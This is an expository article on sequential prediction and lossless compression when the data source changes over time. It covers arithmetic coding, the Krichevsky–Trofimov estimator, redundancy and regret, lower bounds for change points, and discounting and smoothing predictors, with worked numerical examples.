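# Sequential prediction and compression when the data source changes over time

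## Prediction, code length and the assumption of an unchanging source

Sequential prediction is the task of assigning probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence, given the symbols before it. The symbols may be bits, letters, bytes, or the word fragments ("tokens") that language models read. Lossless compression is the task of storing a sequence in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore it exactly. The two problems are nearly equivalent, because any predictor that outputs probabilities can drive a compressor, and the output lengths of any compressor imply a set of predictions. Information theorists call the process that produces the symbols the "source", whether or not it is known. Much of their theory and much working software assume a source that behaves the same way from the first symbol to the last. Real archives, newspapers and message streams change over time, so encoding them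 with a predictor built for an unchanging source takes more bits than necessary.

### From probabilities to bits

Under an ideal code, an outcome with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This number of bits is the outcome's log loss, and the sum over a sequence is the code length. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, a wet day takes 0.51 bits and a dry day takes 1.74. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a year's record takes about 322 bits on average if the forecast is 70% every day, and 365 bits if it is 50%. The losses can be summed because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step predictions, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, put this convenience first among their reasons for measuring predictors by log loss.

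A file can't store a fraction of a bit, such as 0.51 bits, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and divides it into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the piece for the symbol that actually occurred, then divides that piece in the same way for the next symbol, repeating until the sequence ends. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the string AIXI. The model in the example gives the first A a probability of 0.45, so the first interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The letter I has probability 0.6 after A, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After four letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify the final interval. The decoder makes the same predictions and divides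 the intervals in the same way, so it can recover each symbol by finding which piece contains the number.

The width of the final interval equals the probability of the whole sequence, and identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) shows that, with exact arithmetic, the code is always less than 2 bits longer than the ideal length of −log₂ w. This bound covers the entire sequence, however long, so one can treat the ideal code length and the size of the compressed file as the same number.

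Arithmetic coding can use any predictor whose probabilities the encoder and decoder can both compute from the symbols already sent. These probabilities may change at every step. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) identifies this as the advantage of arithmetic coding over the older Huffman coding, which handles changing probabilities less well. A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If a program such as gzip compresses a sequence to L bits, one can assign that sequence the probability 2 to the power −L and derive next-symbol predictions from the differences in compressed length.

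The same framework applies unchanged to language models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the code length of a text under a language model as the sum of the log losses of its tokens, the quantity that training reduces. Machine learning papers usually report the loss in nats, using natural logarithms; a loss of 2 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token.

### Extra bits: redundancy, divergence and regret

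Even with the right probabilities, a code for the rainy town's weather needs an average of 0.88 bits a day. This is the entropy of the source, and no code can average fewer bits in the long run. Redundancy is the extra code length of a predictor compared with a code that knows the true source. It can be negative on a particular sequence. During a week of unbroken rain, a forecaster who said 90% every day uses 1.1 bits in all, while one who gave the true 70% uses 3.6. The expected redundancy, however, is never negative.

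The Kullback–Leibler divergence is that expectation, usually stated per symbol. For a true distribution P and a predicted distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible symbols x. If a coin shows ones 90% of the time and the predictor says 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. Swap the two, so that the coin is fair and the predictor says 90%, and it rises to 0.74. Overconfidence costs more here than vagueness, and a predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite cost.

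All this assumes a true source. Merhav and Feder also treat the deterministic setting, in which the data are a given sequence and nobody assumes that a probability law produced them. Redundancy then has no meaning, and regret replaces it. Regret is the extra code length compared with the best member of a stated comparison class, chosen in hindsight. The class must be limited, because otherwise the best predictor in hindsight is one that gave probability 1 to every symbol that occurred. Its code length is zero bits, and no predictor without advance knowledge of the data can compete with it. A common choice for binary data is the class of all coins with a fixed bias. Small regret means little if even the best member of the class predicts poorly, which becomes important when the data change over time.

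### Stationary sources and how they fail to be stationary

A source is stationary if the joint probabilities of its symbols do not depend on where in the sequence one starts. With a die, the chance of two sixes in a row is the same at throws 1 and 2 as at throws 1,001 and 1,002. The symbols need not be independent. A source in which u nearly always follows q can be stationary, provided the probability of u after q is the same throughout the sequence.

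A source may also be ergodic, which Weissman and Kraning (2009), in *Ergodic Processes*, describe as meaning that a single output, if long enough, reveals all the source's statistics. A single die thrown forever is an ergodic source. Their simplest counterexample is a source that emits either zeros forever or ones forever, each with probability 1/2. It is stationary, since every position has the same even chance of a one, but an observer who sees only zeros never learns that ones were possible. Similarly, if someone picks one loaded die at random from a shop's mixed stock, a lifetime of throws reveals the statistics of that die but not of the others. Weissman and Kraning also state the general theorem that every stationary source is a mixture of ergodic ones.

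A nonstationary source can change abruptly or gradually. A piecewise stationary source is stationary within segments and changes at the boundaries between them, called change points. An example is a car radio that someone switches from a news station to a music station. Veness, White and colleagues define such a source in *Partition Tree Weighting* by a division of time into segments and a separate source for each, so that the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its segments. Drift is gradual change with no sharp boundary, such as the change in a newspaper's vocabulary over fifty years.

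### An adaptive predictor that assumes one coin

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which dates from 1981, is the standard small predictor for binary data. Its rule is

probability of a one = (ones seen + 1/2) / (symbols seen + 1).

The rule above, including its halves, follows from assuming that a coin of unknown bias θ produced the data and averaging the probability of the sequence over all values of θ. The average uses a weight proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which favours biases near 0 and 1. The rule behaves as follows on the string 11110000.

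| Seen so far | Predicted probability of a one | Next symbol | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 111 | 7/8 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1111 | 9/10 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 11110 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 111100 | 9/14 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 1111000 | 9/16 | 0 | 1.19 |

The total is 9.87 bits. If the source is one coin, learning its bias in this way adds few bits. Willems and colleagues prove that on any binary string of length n the KT estimator needs at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than the best fixed coin, or about 11 bits for a million symbols. They add that no such uniform bound holds for the older Laplace rule, (ones seen + 1) / (symbols seen + 2). On a run of a thousand ones, Laplace's rule uses 10 bits and the KT estimator uses 5.8.

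The table distinguishes two properties of the KT estimator that people often confuse. The estimator is adaptive, because it starts with no information about the coin and moves its predictions towards the symbol frequencies in the stream. It also assumes that one coin produced every symbol, so the order of the symbols doesn't affect the total code length. The string 10101010 also takes 9.87 bits, as does every other arrangement of four ones and four zeros. The oldest symbol counts as much as the latest one, and after a million symbols, a new one can change the prediction by at most about one part in a million.

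The proven bound holds for 11110000, as it does for every string. The best single coin for that string is a fair one, which gives a code length of 8 bits, so the regret is only 1.87 bits. If the comparison class allows a different coin for each half, the best choice is a coin that always shows one followed by a coin that always shows zero. That pair gives a code length of 0 bits, so the regret is the full 9.87 bits. The bound still holds when the source changes, but it compares the estimator only with the best single coin, which is then a poor predictor.

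### Stationary as a whole, different in each stretch

Whether a source is stationary can depend on the level of description. Suppose there are two coins, one showing ones 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks one at random, tosses it, and before each further toss swaps coins with probability 1/100. Stretches with the same coin last 100 tosses on average, so the record contains blocks of mostly ones and blocks of mostly zeros. Given the swap times, the sequence is piecewise stationary. If the swap times are not given, the process as a whole is stationary. For example, every position has the same chance of a one, and every pair of neighbouring positions has the same joint probabilities.

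A source that switches at random among stationary subsources can be both stationary and ergodic. In *Hidden Markov Processes*, Ephraim and Merhav (2002) call this a composite source and explain that it inherits both properties from the switch. They report that about 50 subsources, with a switch that may move every 10 to 400 milliseconds, represent human speech adequately. If the switch stays forever in its randomly chosen first position, the source is stationary but not ergodic. The KT estimator is the ideal predictor for a source of this kind, in which a coin is drawn once from a bag holding coins of every bias and then used for every toss.

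On the two-coin process, the KT estimator settles near 1/2 and uses about 1 bit per toss. The ideal predictor uses between 0.49 and 0.55 bits. The lower figure assumes that the predictor is always told which coin made the previous toss, and the upper figure adds the bits needed to transmit the swaps to those needed for the tosses. The ideal predictor is a stationary model, yet it reacts within a few tosses of a swap. The KT estimator therefore does poorly because of its narrower assumption that the coin has no memory. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) introduces the KT estimator under the heading of sources that are both memoryless and stationary.

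Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) go further in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, arguing that stationarity is a property of models, never of data, and that "nonstationary" should be used only when the change is a deterministic function of time. They show a synthetic series with a large upward step at time 70 and a smaller drop at time 120. Most analysts would divide it into three regimes, although a stationary process generated it. The example is a sound warning against inferring regimes from a graph, especially in their field, hydrology, where an unfounded claim of nonstationarity leads engineers to understate risk. The needs of compression are different, because a stationary switching model has to specify how often the source switches and which subsources exist. The piecewise stationary definition of Veness and colleagues leaves both open, so it also covers a switch to a coin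 that has never appeared before. Much of the compression literature therefore uses "nonstationary" more loosely, for sources that drift or change suddenly.

### Why real data change

Topics change, even within one collection. Delétang and colleagues train small networks on the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia file and test them on the first billion, which they regard as a significant shift in distribution. Formats can also change within a single file. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Universal compression* (2016) mention an executable program with a long stretch of English text in the middle, for which a coder might switch temporarily to a model of English.

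A source can change because new users bring new habits. Ephraim and Merhav note that speakers share much the same set of speech sounds but each switches among them in a characteristic pattern, so a change of speaker changes the source even when every subsource stays the same. Sometimes only the way the data is collected changes. When a weather station replaces its thermometer, or a server starts writing its timestamps in another style, the symbols change although the process being recorded has not.

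### Three places where adaptation can happen

A predictor can respond to such changes in its running counts, in the context that a neural network reads, or in the network's parameters.

Keeping running counts is the oldest method and requires the least computation. The context-tree weighting method of Willems and colleagues keeps a separate pair of counts for each short string of preceding bits and applies the KT estimator to each pair. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses the version for larger alphabets, in which the probability of a symbol is its count plus 1/2, divided by the total count plus half the alphabet size. Such a predictor takes preceding symbols into account, but it still assumes that the probabilities in each context stay fixed, so that the letters that have followed "th" will keep following it at the same rates. *Adaptive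 Context Tree Weighting* (2012) describes the usual estimator as appropriate only for stationary sources and replaces it with one that discounts old counts. Partition tree weighting, by Veness and colleagues, instead averages over many ways of cutting the sequence into segments.

A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed during use, can still adapt through its context because it conditions each prediction on the text just before it. An unfamiliar surname takes many bits to encode when it first appears in an article and fewer when it appears again. Delétang and colleagues call this kind of compression offline, because all the training took place beforehand on other data. The context has a limited length, and in their experiments the models started with an empty context every 2,048 bytes. Models differ in how far context can make up for unsuitable training. A network with 3.2 million parameters,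 trained only on Wikipedia text, compressed the billion-byte Wikipedia file to 17.0% of its original size but expanded recorded speech to 228% of its original size.

A model adapts its parameters by continuing to train on the sequence being compressed. In the online setting that Delétang and colleagues describe, the network starts from pseudo-random parameters and learns from the data as it compresses them. The decoder has to repeat every training step to arrive at the same probabilities, which makes the method slow. Dynamic evaluation, a related procedure, scores each part of the sequence and then updates the parameters on it by gradient steps. It can start from an already trained model.

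Code lengths from frozen and online models are not directly comparable, because a decoder for a frozen model must already have the model's parameters. Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, compressed the same Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its size, but including the parameters in the message at 2 bytes each raises the figure to 1,409%. Besides the compressed data, an online coder has to send only the training program, because the decoder can rebuild the parameters as it decodes the stream.

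## What a change in the source costs in theory

A predictor that has to learn its source from the data needs some extra bits, even if the source never changes. Theorems about stationary sources bound the number of extra bits. A change in the source adds more, and for abrupt changes a formula gives the smallest possible addition.

### Guarantees for stationary sources

Lempel–Ziv coding, the family of methods that includes gzip, has the most widely applicable guarantee. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel's 1978 version cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet occurred as a phrase. For example, it cuts 000110100 into 0, 00, 1, 10 and 100. Every phrase is an earlier phrase (or nothing) followed by one more symbol, so the encoder sends a pointer to the earlier phrase and then the symbol. The more repetitive the sequence, the longer the phrases and the fewer pointers the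 encoder sends. On any stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet, the bits per symbol approach the entropy rate, which is the limit, as n grows, of the entropy of a block of n symbols divided by n.

The theorem does not establish how fast this happens. Feder and Merhav (1998) point out in *Hierarchical Universal Coding* that Lempel–Ziv coding also does not take advantage of a simple source. For n flips of a coin of unknown bias, the best codes have a total redundancy of about ½ log₂ n bits, and Lempel–Ziv coding has a higher redundancy.

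For a smaller class, Willems and colleagues prove a bound with every term spelled out. The class consists of tree sources, in which the next bit depends on a few preceding bits, and how many depends on what those bits are. In their example the chance of a one is 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. If K is the number of such contexts and M the number of bits that describe which contexts matter, context tree weighting has a redundancy of at most

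M + K × (½ log₂(n/K) + 1) + 2 bits

on every sequence of at least K symbols. The middle term is the KT estimator's learning cost, once per context, and the final 2 bits come from arithmetic coding. With contexts of up to three bits allowed, M is 5 in the example, so a file of a million symbols takes at most 38 bits more than it would with the true probabilities.

No single bound of this kind can cover all stationary ergodic sources. For example, a source that repeats one fixed string of a million bits forever, starting at a random point, is stationary and ergodic. Its entropy rate is zero because nothing new appears after the first cycle. But for most such strings, a coder that doesn't already have the string needs about a million bits to encode that cycle, and for any file length there are sources with longer cycles. Paul Shields proved in 1993 that no universal rate exists for ergodic sources,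 as Linder, Lugosi and Zeger recount in *Fixed-Rate Universal Lossy Source Coding and Rates of Convergence for Memoryless Sources* (1995). *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) gives a strong form of the result. It rules out even a rate that each source has to meet only beyond some file length, which may differ between sources. The Lempel–Ziv theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a file of a given size, whether or not the source changes.

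### One change in 2,048 symbols

Take a file of 2,048 independent binary symbols in which the chance of a one is 0.1 for the first 1,024 and 0.9 for the rest. A code that knows both coins and the change point needs, per symbol of the first half,

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

on average. The second half is a mirror image with the same figure, so the file takes about 960 bits.

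Suppose instead that the code keeps using the first coin's probabilities. After the change, nine symbols in ten are ones, which this code stores at 3.32 bits each, and the rest are zeros, which take 0.15 bits each. The average is 0.9 × 3.322 + 0.1 × 0.152 = 3.005 bits per symbol, 2.54 bits more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins. Over 1,024 symbols it adds about 2,600 bits, making the compressed file larger than the original.

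A single KT estimator running through the whole file does better because it learns. Its code length depends only on the final counts, which will be close to 1,024 ones and 1,024 zeros. For a sequence of *a* ones and *a* zeros, the KT rule gives a probability equal to the number of ways to arrange them, divided by 2 to the power 4*a*. With *a* = 1,024, the code length is 2,054 bits, of which about 1,090 are wasted. Most of the waste arises because the estimator treats the file as the output of a fair coin, using 1 bit per symbol instead of 0.469. Over 2,048 symbols, the extra 0.531 bits per symbol add up to 1,088 bits.

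Nearly all the excess bits come after the change. The first half takes about 485 bits, fewer than 5 above the ideal, and the second takes about 1,569. Just after the change, the estimator still assigns a one probability 0.10, so each symbol takes 3 bits on average. Halfway through the second half, the probability has risen to 0.37 and the average code length has fallen to 1.37 bits per symbol. By the end of the file, the probability is 0.50 and the average is 1 bit, about twice the ideal for the new coin.

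If the KT estimator restarts its counts at the change, it codes each half of 1,024 symbols separately. By the bound of Willems and colleagues, it then uses at most ½ log₂ 1,024 + 1 = 6 bits more on each half than any single coin would, including the true one, so at most 12 bits more in total. The decoder also needs the location of the restart. There are 2,047 possible places, plus the option of no restart, and specifying one of these 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits.

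| Code | Average length in bits | Extra over the true source |
|---|---|---|
| Both coins and the change point known | 960 | 0 |
| Probability of a one fixed at 0.1 | 3,557 | 2,597 |
| One KT estimator for the whole file | 2,054 | 1,093 |
| KT estimator restarted at the change | 970 | 9 (at most 12) |
| The same, plus 11 bits for the position | 981 | 20 (at most 23) |

The comparison depends on how long the new regime lasts. If the second coin continued forever, the fixed code would waste 2.54 bits on every further symbol. The pooled KT estimator's old counts would become negligible, and its total waste from the change would level off near 2,600 bits, apart from the usual slow growth of the learning overhead. Its waste per symbol would approach zero, which is one reason limit theorems are a poor guide to files whose source changes.

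Remembering recent symbols can partly replace a restart. A one is more likely to have come from the second coin, so 82% of the ones in the whole file are followed by another one. An estimator that keeps separate counts for each preceding bit needs about 1,400 bits, and one that keeps separate counts for each preceding pair of bits needs about 1,230. Context tree weighting would therefore recover much of the loss on this file by treating the change as if it were a pattern in a tree source.

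### Two measures of the same failure

The KT estimator's guarantee still holds when the source changes, as it did on the string 11110000. For 2,048 symbols, its code length is at most 6.5 bits more than that of the best single coin, which here is almost exactly fair and gives 2,048 bits. The estimator's regret against single coins is about 6 bits, but its redundancy against the true source is 1,093 bits.

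The problem is clear under a stricter criterion, adaptive regret, which *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) discusses. Adaptive regret is the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of the sequence, with the comparison predictor chosen separately for each stretch. The pooled estimator's regret is about 1,090 bits on the second half of the file alone. If a predictor's adaptive regret never exceeds R, its regret against the best sequence of predictors with C switches is at most (C + 1) × R, because that sequence has C + 1 segments and the regret on each is at most R.

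### The least a change can cost

To name the restart position in advance, an encoder must first read the whole file. It can avoid this by using 2,048 predictors, one that never restarts its counts and others that restart after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,047 symbols. The file's probability is then the average of the probabilities that these predictors assign to it. This average is at least 1/2,048 of the probability from the predictor with the right restart, so the code length is at most 11 bits longer than that predictor's. The encoder and decoder can compute the average one symbol at a time, without knowing about the change in advance.

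Could a cleverer code save most of the 20-odd bits? Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, proved that it could not, for large n. For a source with C abrupt changes at unknown positions and k unknown parameters in each segment, the minimum redundancy is about

(C + 1) × k × ½ log₂ n + C × log₂ n bits.

The two-coin file has C = 1 and k = 1, so the formula gives 11 + 11 = 22 bits. The formula leaves out a few bits that do not grow with n, so the actual average of 20 can be slightly lower.

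The two terms differ by a factor of two because code length is less sensitive to a small error in a probability than to a small error in a position. If a code uses a bias that is off by a small amount ε, the waste over n symbols grows as n × ε², so an error of about 1/√n wastes only a bit or a few bits. There are about √n distinguishable biases at that spacing, and specifying one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. Misplacing the change point wastes bits in direct proportion to the error, at 2.54 bits per symbol in the example. A coder that allowed restarts only at even positions would save 1 bit in specifying the position, but it would be one symbol off half the time and lose an average of 1.27 bits. The position is therefore worth sending almost exactly, which takes log₂ n bits because there are about n positions to choose from.

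Detecting a small change in a short file may save nothing. With coins of 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, a single KT estimator uses about 20 extra bits on 2,048 symbols. Restarting it and encoding the position of the change also takes about 20 extra bits.

Merhav's bound applies to almost every combination of parameters and change points. It cannot apply to all of them, because a code that always restarts at position 1,025 needs no bits for the position when the change happens there. Feder and Merhav show that such exceptions must be rare. They compare any given code with one that averages over all sources in a class according to chosen weights. The sources on which the given code's expected length is more than c bits shorter have a total weight of at most 2 to the power −c. For a difference of more than 10 bits, that is less than one source in a thousand, by weight. The proof uses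 the fact that the probabilities implied by a code's lengths cannot add up to more than 1, so short codes for some files mean long codes for others.

Merhav gives a sequential encoder that reaches the lower bound without knowing the file's length in advance. *Low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources* (Shamir and Merhav, 1999) gives a method that reaches it with computation per symbol that grows in proportion to the number of symbols already seen. *Asymptotically optimal low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources* (Shamir and Costello, 2000) gives one that needs only a fixed amount of computation per symbol to reach the bound when the number of changes is bounded.

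Much the same penalty applies without the assumption that the source is random. György and colleagues report that, for log loss and similar losses, the worst-case regret against the best predictor with C switches is at least of order (C + 1) × log n. This agreement matters in practice because a real archive rarely comes with a credible probability model of its changes.

### Regimes that return

Many sources return to an earlier regime. A log file alternates between day and night traffic, and a conversation alternates between two speakers. A coder that keeps what it learned about a regime can avoid relearning it when it returns.

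Shamir and Costello (2004), in *Universal lossless coding for sources with repeating statistics*, derive the corresponding lower bound. The minimum is ½ log₂ d bits for each unknown parameter of each distinct regime, where d is the average total time that a regime is active in the file. Each change point adds log₂ m bits, where m is the average segment length. Each return to an old regime adds log₂ s bits to identify it among the s regimes. The saving comes from the first term, which now counts regimes instead of segments.

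The number of bits a coder saves by remembering regimes depends on the number of parameters. Suppose a file of 1,048,576 symbols has 1,024 segments of 1,024 symbols each, and four regimes that share the time equally. With an alphabet of 16 letters, each regime has 15 free parameters. A coder that learns every segment from scratch needs 1,024 × 15 × 5 = 76,800 extra bits for parameters and 10,230 for the change points, or about 87,000 in total. A coder that remembers the regimes needs 540 extra bits for parameters, the same 10,230 for the change points and 2,040 to identify the returning regimes, or about 12,800 in total. For binary coins, with one parameter each, the total falls only from 15,350 to about 12,300, because the change points account for most of it.

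The advantage disappears when the number of regimes, s, is large compared with the segment length. Pointing to an old regime then takes at least as many bits as learning a new one, so Shamir and Costello's minimum is the same as the general one, which is ½ log₂ m bits for each parameter in every segment and log₂ m bits for each change point.

### Frequent changes and arbitrary ones

With a fixed number of changes, the overhead per symbol shrinks as the file grows. The 22 bits for one change are 0.011 bits per symbol in a file of 2,048 symbols. In a file of a million symbols, the formula gives 40 bits, or 0.00004 per symbol. The overhead per symbol stops shrinking when the number of changes grows in proportion to n. If binary segments last m symbols on average, the general bound is about 1.5 × log₂ m / m bits per symbol at any file length. That is 0.015 bits for segments of 1,000 symbols and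 0.10 for segments of 100. For segments of 10, the formula gives 0.50, though it is rough at such lengths. Adapting to the coins 0.1 and 0.9 saves at most 0.53 bits per symbol, so with segments of 10 the overhead cancels almost all of the saving.

Part of this redundancy depends on what counts as the source. In the process that swaps two coins with probability 1/100 at each toss, the swap times have an entropy of 0.081 bits per toss. Those bits count as redundancy when the comparison is with a code that is given the swap times, but as part of the source's entropy if the random swapping belongs to the source.

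Feder and Merhav consider the extreme case, the arbitrarily varying source, in which an unknown sequence of states determines which of several known coins produces each symbol. They had shown in *Universal coding for arbitrarily varying sources* (1995) that the minimum redundancy splits into two parts, one for how often each state occurs and one for the order of the states. In the 1998 paper they show that, per symbol, the first part shrinks like log n / n, while the second tends to a positive constant even though the coins are known. For most orderings of the states, the best attainable code length is the same as if the state were drawn independently at random for each symbol, with probabilities equal to the states' actual frequencies.

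For coins of 0.1 and 0.9, each in use half the time, such a random draw produces a string of fair bits. The best attainable rate for most orderings is therefore 1 bit per symbol, of which 0.531 is redundancy. The pooled KT estimator achieved this rate on the 2,048-symbol file. Its 1,093 extra bits were avoidable there because all the symbols from each coin stood together, which is true of only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. The attainable rate also depends on how often each coin is used. If the second coin is in use only a tenth of the time, ones make up 18% of the file and the rate is 0.68 bits per symbol. Feder and Merhav contrast this with earlier results for fixed-rate codes, which had to allow for the worst possible frequencies.

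Without even a list of possible coins, no useful guarantee remains. Merhav and Feder describe an adversary who looks at a deterministic predictor's output and always chooses the symbol with the larger loss. For binary data that is the symbol with the lower probability, so every symbol takes at least 1 bit to encode. György and colleagues likewise rule out matching a comparison predictor on all sequences if that predictor may switch at every step. A coder can still ensure that it never uses more than 1 bit per symbol by always predicting 1/2.

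### Switching by a computable rule

A source may change often and still be manageable if its changes follow a rule. If the source switches at every prime-numbered position, for example, a short program can list all the change points, and a predictor that contains the program needs no further bits to locate them. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) presents a universal predictor that handles schedules of this type without being given them. It allows any primitive recursive schedule, meaning one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs always halt. Primitive recursive predictors include all finite-state predictors and context trees of fixed depth. Leshem also includes trained language models with fixed weights and finite precision, if their computation is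 limited in the same way.

Because the form of these programs guarantees that they halt, one can list them all. The superpredictor takes a weighted average of their forecasts. Predictor number e joins the average at step e(e + 1)/2 with an initial weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), so that only finitely many predictors run at any time. The weights then depend on performance, falling exponentially with accumulated loss. After N symbols of any binary sequence, the superpredictor's loss exceeds that of predictor e by at most

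e(e + 1)/2 + √N × [ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43].

Divided by N, this tends to zero for every fixed e.

The theorem on switching follows from this guarantee. Suppose there are finitely many independent, stationary ergodic sources with computable probabilities, and a primitive recursive schedule decides which one emits the next symbol while the others pause. The list includes a predictor with this schedule built in. It sorts the past symbols by source and applies prediction by partial matching, a compression method that combines contexts of different lengths, to each stream separately. This reaches the lowest achievable error rate on every stream, and the superpredictor's average loss converges to that of the schedule-aware predictor. The schedule may switch sources at every step, and the share of time each source is active need not converge.

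Leshem also proves that no computable predictor can do better in the long run. This result requires independent sources, since otherwise symbols from one could help predict another. Another theorem covers hidden Markov sources whose probabilities change over time by a primitive recursive rule, which can include gradual drift. For these sources, the excess loss over the best predictor that sees only the observed symbols is at most of order √(N log N).

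The restriction to a limited class of rules is unavoidable. For every computable predictor, Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which its expected error is at least 1/3 at each step, while some other computable predictor makes no errors. The construction implements Merhav and Feder's adversary as a program. The switching theorem also doesn't help with changes that follow no rule, such as news events. Each of those changes still requires about log n extra bits.

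These theorems are about the number of wrong guesses, and the results do not carry over directly to bits. Suppose a source alternates between coins that show ones 10% and 40% of the time. The best guess is always zero, so ignoring the switches causes no extra errors. But a code that uses the pooled probability of 25% throughout needs 0.09 more bits per symbol than one that uses the current coin's probability. Leshem expects the results to extend to log loss by averaging probabilities, with a regret against each listed predictor that does not grow with sequence length, but leaves the details to future work.

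The superpredictor is not a practical algorithm. Leshem claims that it is computable but not that it runs in a usable time, since the programs in its list always halt but may take astronomically long to do so. A useful predictor may also appear very late in the list. If the list is ordered by program length, a 100-bit program can have a number near 2 to the power 100, and the superpredictor would first consult it after about 10⁶⁰ symbols.

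## Predictors designed to allow for change

By Merhav's lower bound, one change at an unknown position in a file of 2,048 binary symbols adds at least about 20 bits to the compressed length. How close a practical predictor comes to this minimum depends largely on how much computation it uses per symbol. The fastest predictors give old symbols less weight. Slower ones average over many ways of cutting the file into segments or of switching between ready-made predictors.

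### Ways of forgetting

A sliding window is the most direct way to discard old data. The predictor applies the KT rule to the last w symbols only, so at each step it adds the newest symbol to its counts and subtracts the one that has just left the window. It has to store the whole window so that it can subtract the right symbol. A predictor with periodic resets avoids this storage by setting its counts back to zero at intervals, but its predictions then start from 1/2 again, even if the source has not changed.

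Count scaling reduces the influence of old symbols without discarding them entirely. *On Probability Estimation via Relative Frequencies and Discount* (Mattern, 2013) analyses a version that predicts each symbol by its share of the total count. When the total is about to pass a threshold, the method multiplies every count by a factor below 1 and rounds down, but keeps each count at 1 or more so that no symbol gets probability zero. With a factor of 1/2 and a threshold of 256, counts of 192 ones and 64 zeros become 96 and 32. The predicted probability of a one is still 75%, but each new symbol now changes it about twice as much. The threshold also limits the storage each counter needs, which matters because a compressor may keep millions of counters for different contexts.

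Discounting shrinks the counts a little at every step instead of a lot now and then. *Combining non-stationary prediction, optimization and mixing for data compression* (2013) gives the update for a binary source. Let x be 1 if the latest symbol was a one and 0 otherwise, and let λ be a factor slightly below 1. Then

S ← λS + x, T ← λT + 1,

and the next predicted probability of a one is S/T. The same update moves the old prediction p to p + (x − p)/T, a fraction 1/T of the way towards the latest symbol. For λ = 0.98, T settles at 1/(1 − λ) = 50, and a symbol seen 50 steps ago has 36% of the weight of the latest one.

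Once T has settled, the counts are unnecessary. The predictor can store the probability itself and update it by

p ← αp + (1 − α)x,

where α plays the part of λ. This is probability smoothing, which most members of the PAQ family of compression programs use. For a binary source it needs one stored number per context and the same small amount of work at each step.

### The best length of memory

Lengthening a predictor's memory makes its estimates less noisy but delays its reaction to change. For probability smoothing, a short calculation gives the best compromise, with the memory defined as w = 1/(1 − α) symbols.

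Suppose first that the source has been a coin of bias θ for a long time. The prediction is a weighted average of past tosses, with a variance of about θ(1 − θ)/(2w). An estimate that is off by a small ε wastes about 0.72 × ε²/(θ(1 − θ)) bits per symbol. Replacing ε² with the variance cancels the factor θ(1 − θ), so the average waste is about 0.36/w bits per symbol for any coin. It stays at that level for as long as the source is unchanged, whereas the waste of the ordinary KT estimator shrinks towards zero.

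After the coin's bias changes, the average gap between the prediction and the new bias shrinks by the factor α at each step, or by a factor of 2.7 every w symbols. Doubling w doubles the time the predictor spends at each size of error, so the slow adjustment wastes K × w bits in total, where K depends on the old and new biases. For a change from 0.1 to 0.9, adding up the divergences during the adjustment gives K = 1.12.

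A segment of m symbols therefore costs about

0.36 m/w + K w

extra bits. The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at w = √(0.36 m/K), and it then comes to 1.2 × √(K m). The extra code length per segment thus grows with the square root of the segment length. For segments of 100,000 symbols that alternate between the coins 0.1 and 0.9, the best memory is about 180 symbols and the cost is about 400 bits per segment. With a memory three times too short or three times too long, the formula gives about 670 bits. Merhav's minimum for a file of a million symbols is only about 30 bits per segment, because an ideal code has a long memory within a segment and none across its boundaries. A constant discount factor can't provide both.

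### Guarantees for smoothing

The calculation above gives an average for known coins. Mattern (2015), in *On Probability Estimation by Exponential Smoothing*, proves a bound of the same form that holds for every binary sequence. It compares smoothing with the best choice of a separate coin for each of s segments. If the first prediction is 1/2 and the memory is long, the extra code length in a file of n symbols is at most about

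s × (1 + 2.37 w + 1.44 n/w) bits.

In the proof, the worst inputs are a string of zeros and a string of zeros ending in a single one. Coding a long run of zeros takes up to 2.37w bits if the initial prediction strongly favours ones. The 1.44 n/w bits are for coding a single one after a run of zeros that may be as long as the file. During such a run, smoothing multiplies the predicted probability of a one by α at every step, so that probability falls exponentially. With a memory of 100 symbols, a one after 1,000 zeros takes 15.5 bits, compared with 11.0 under the KT estimator. With a memory of 780, a one after a million zeros would take about 1,850 bits.

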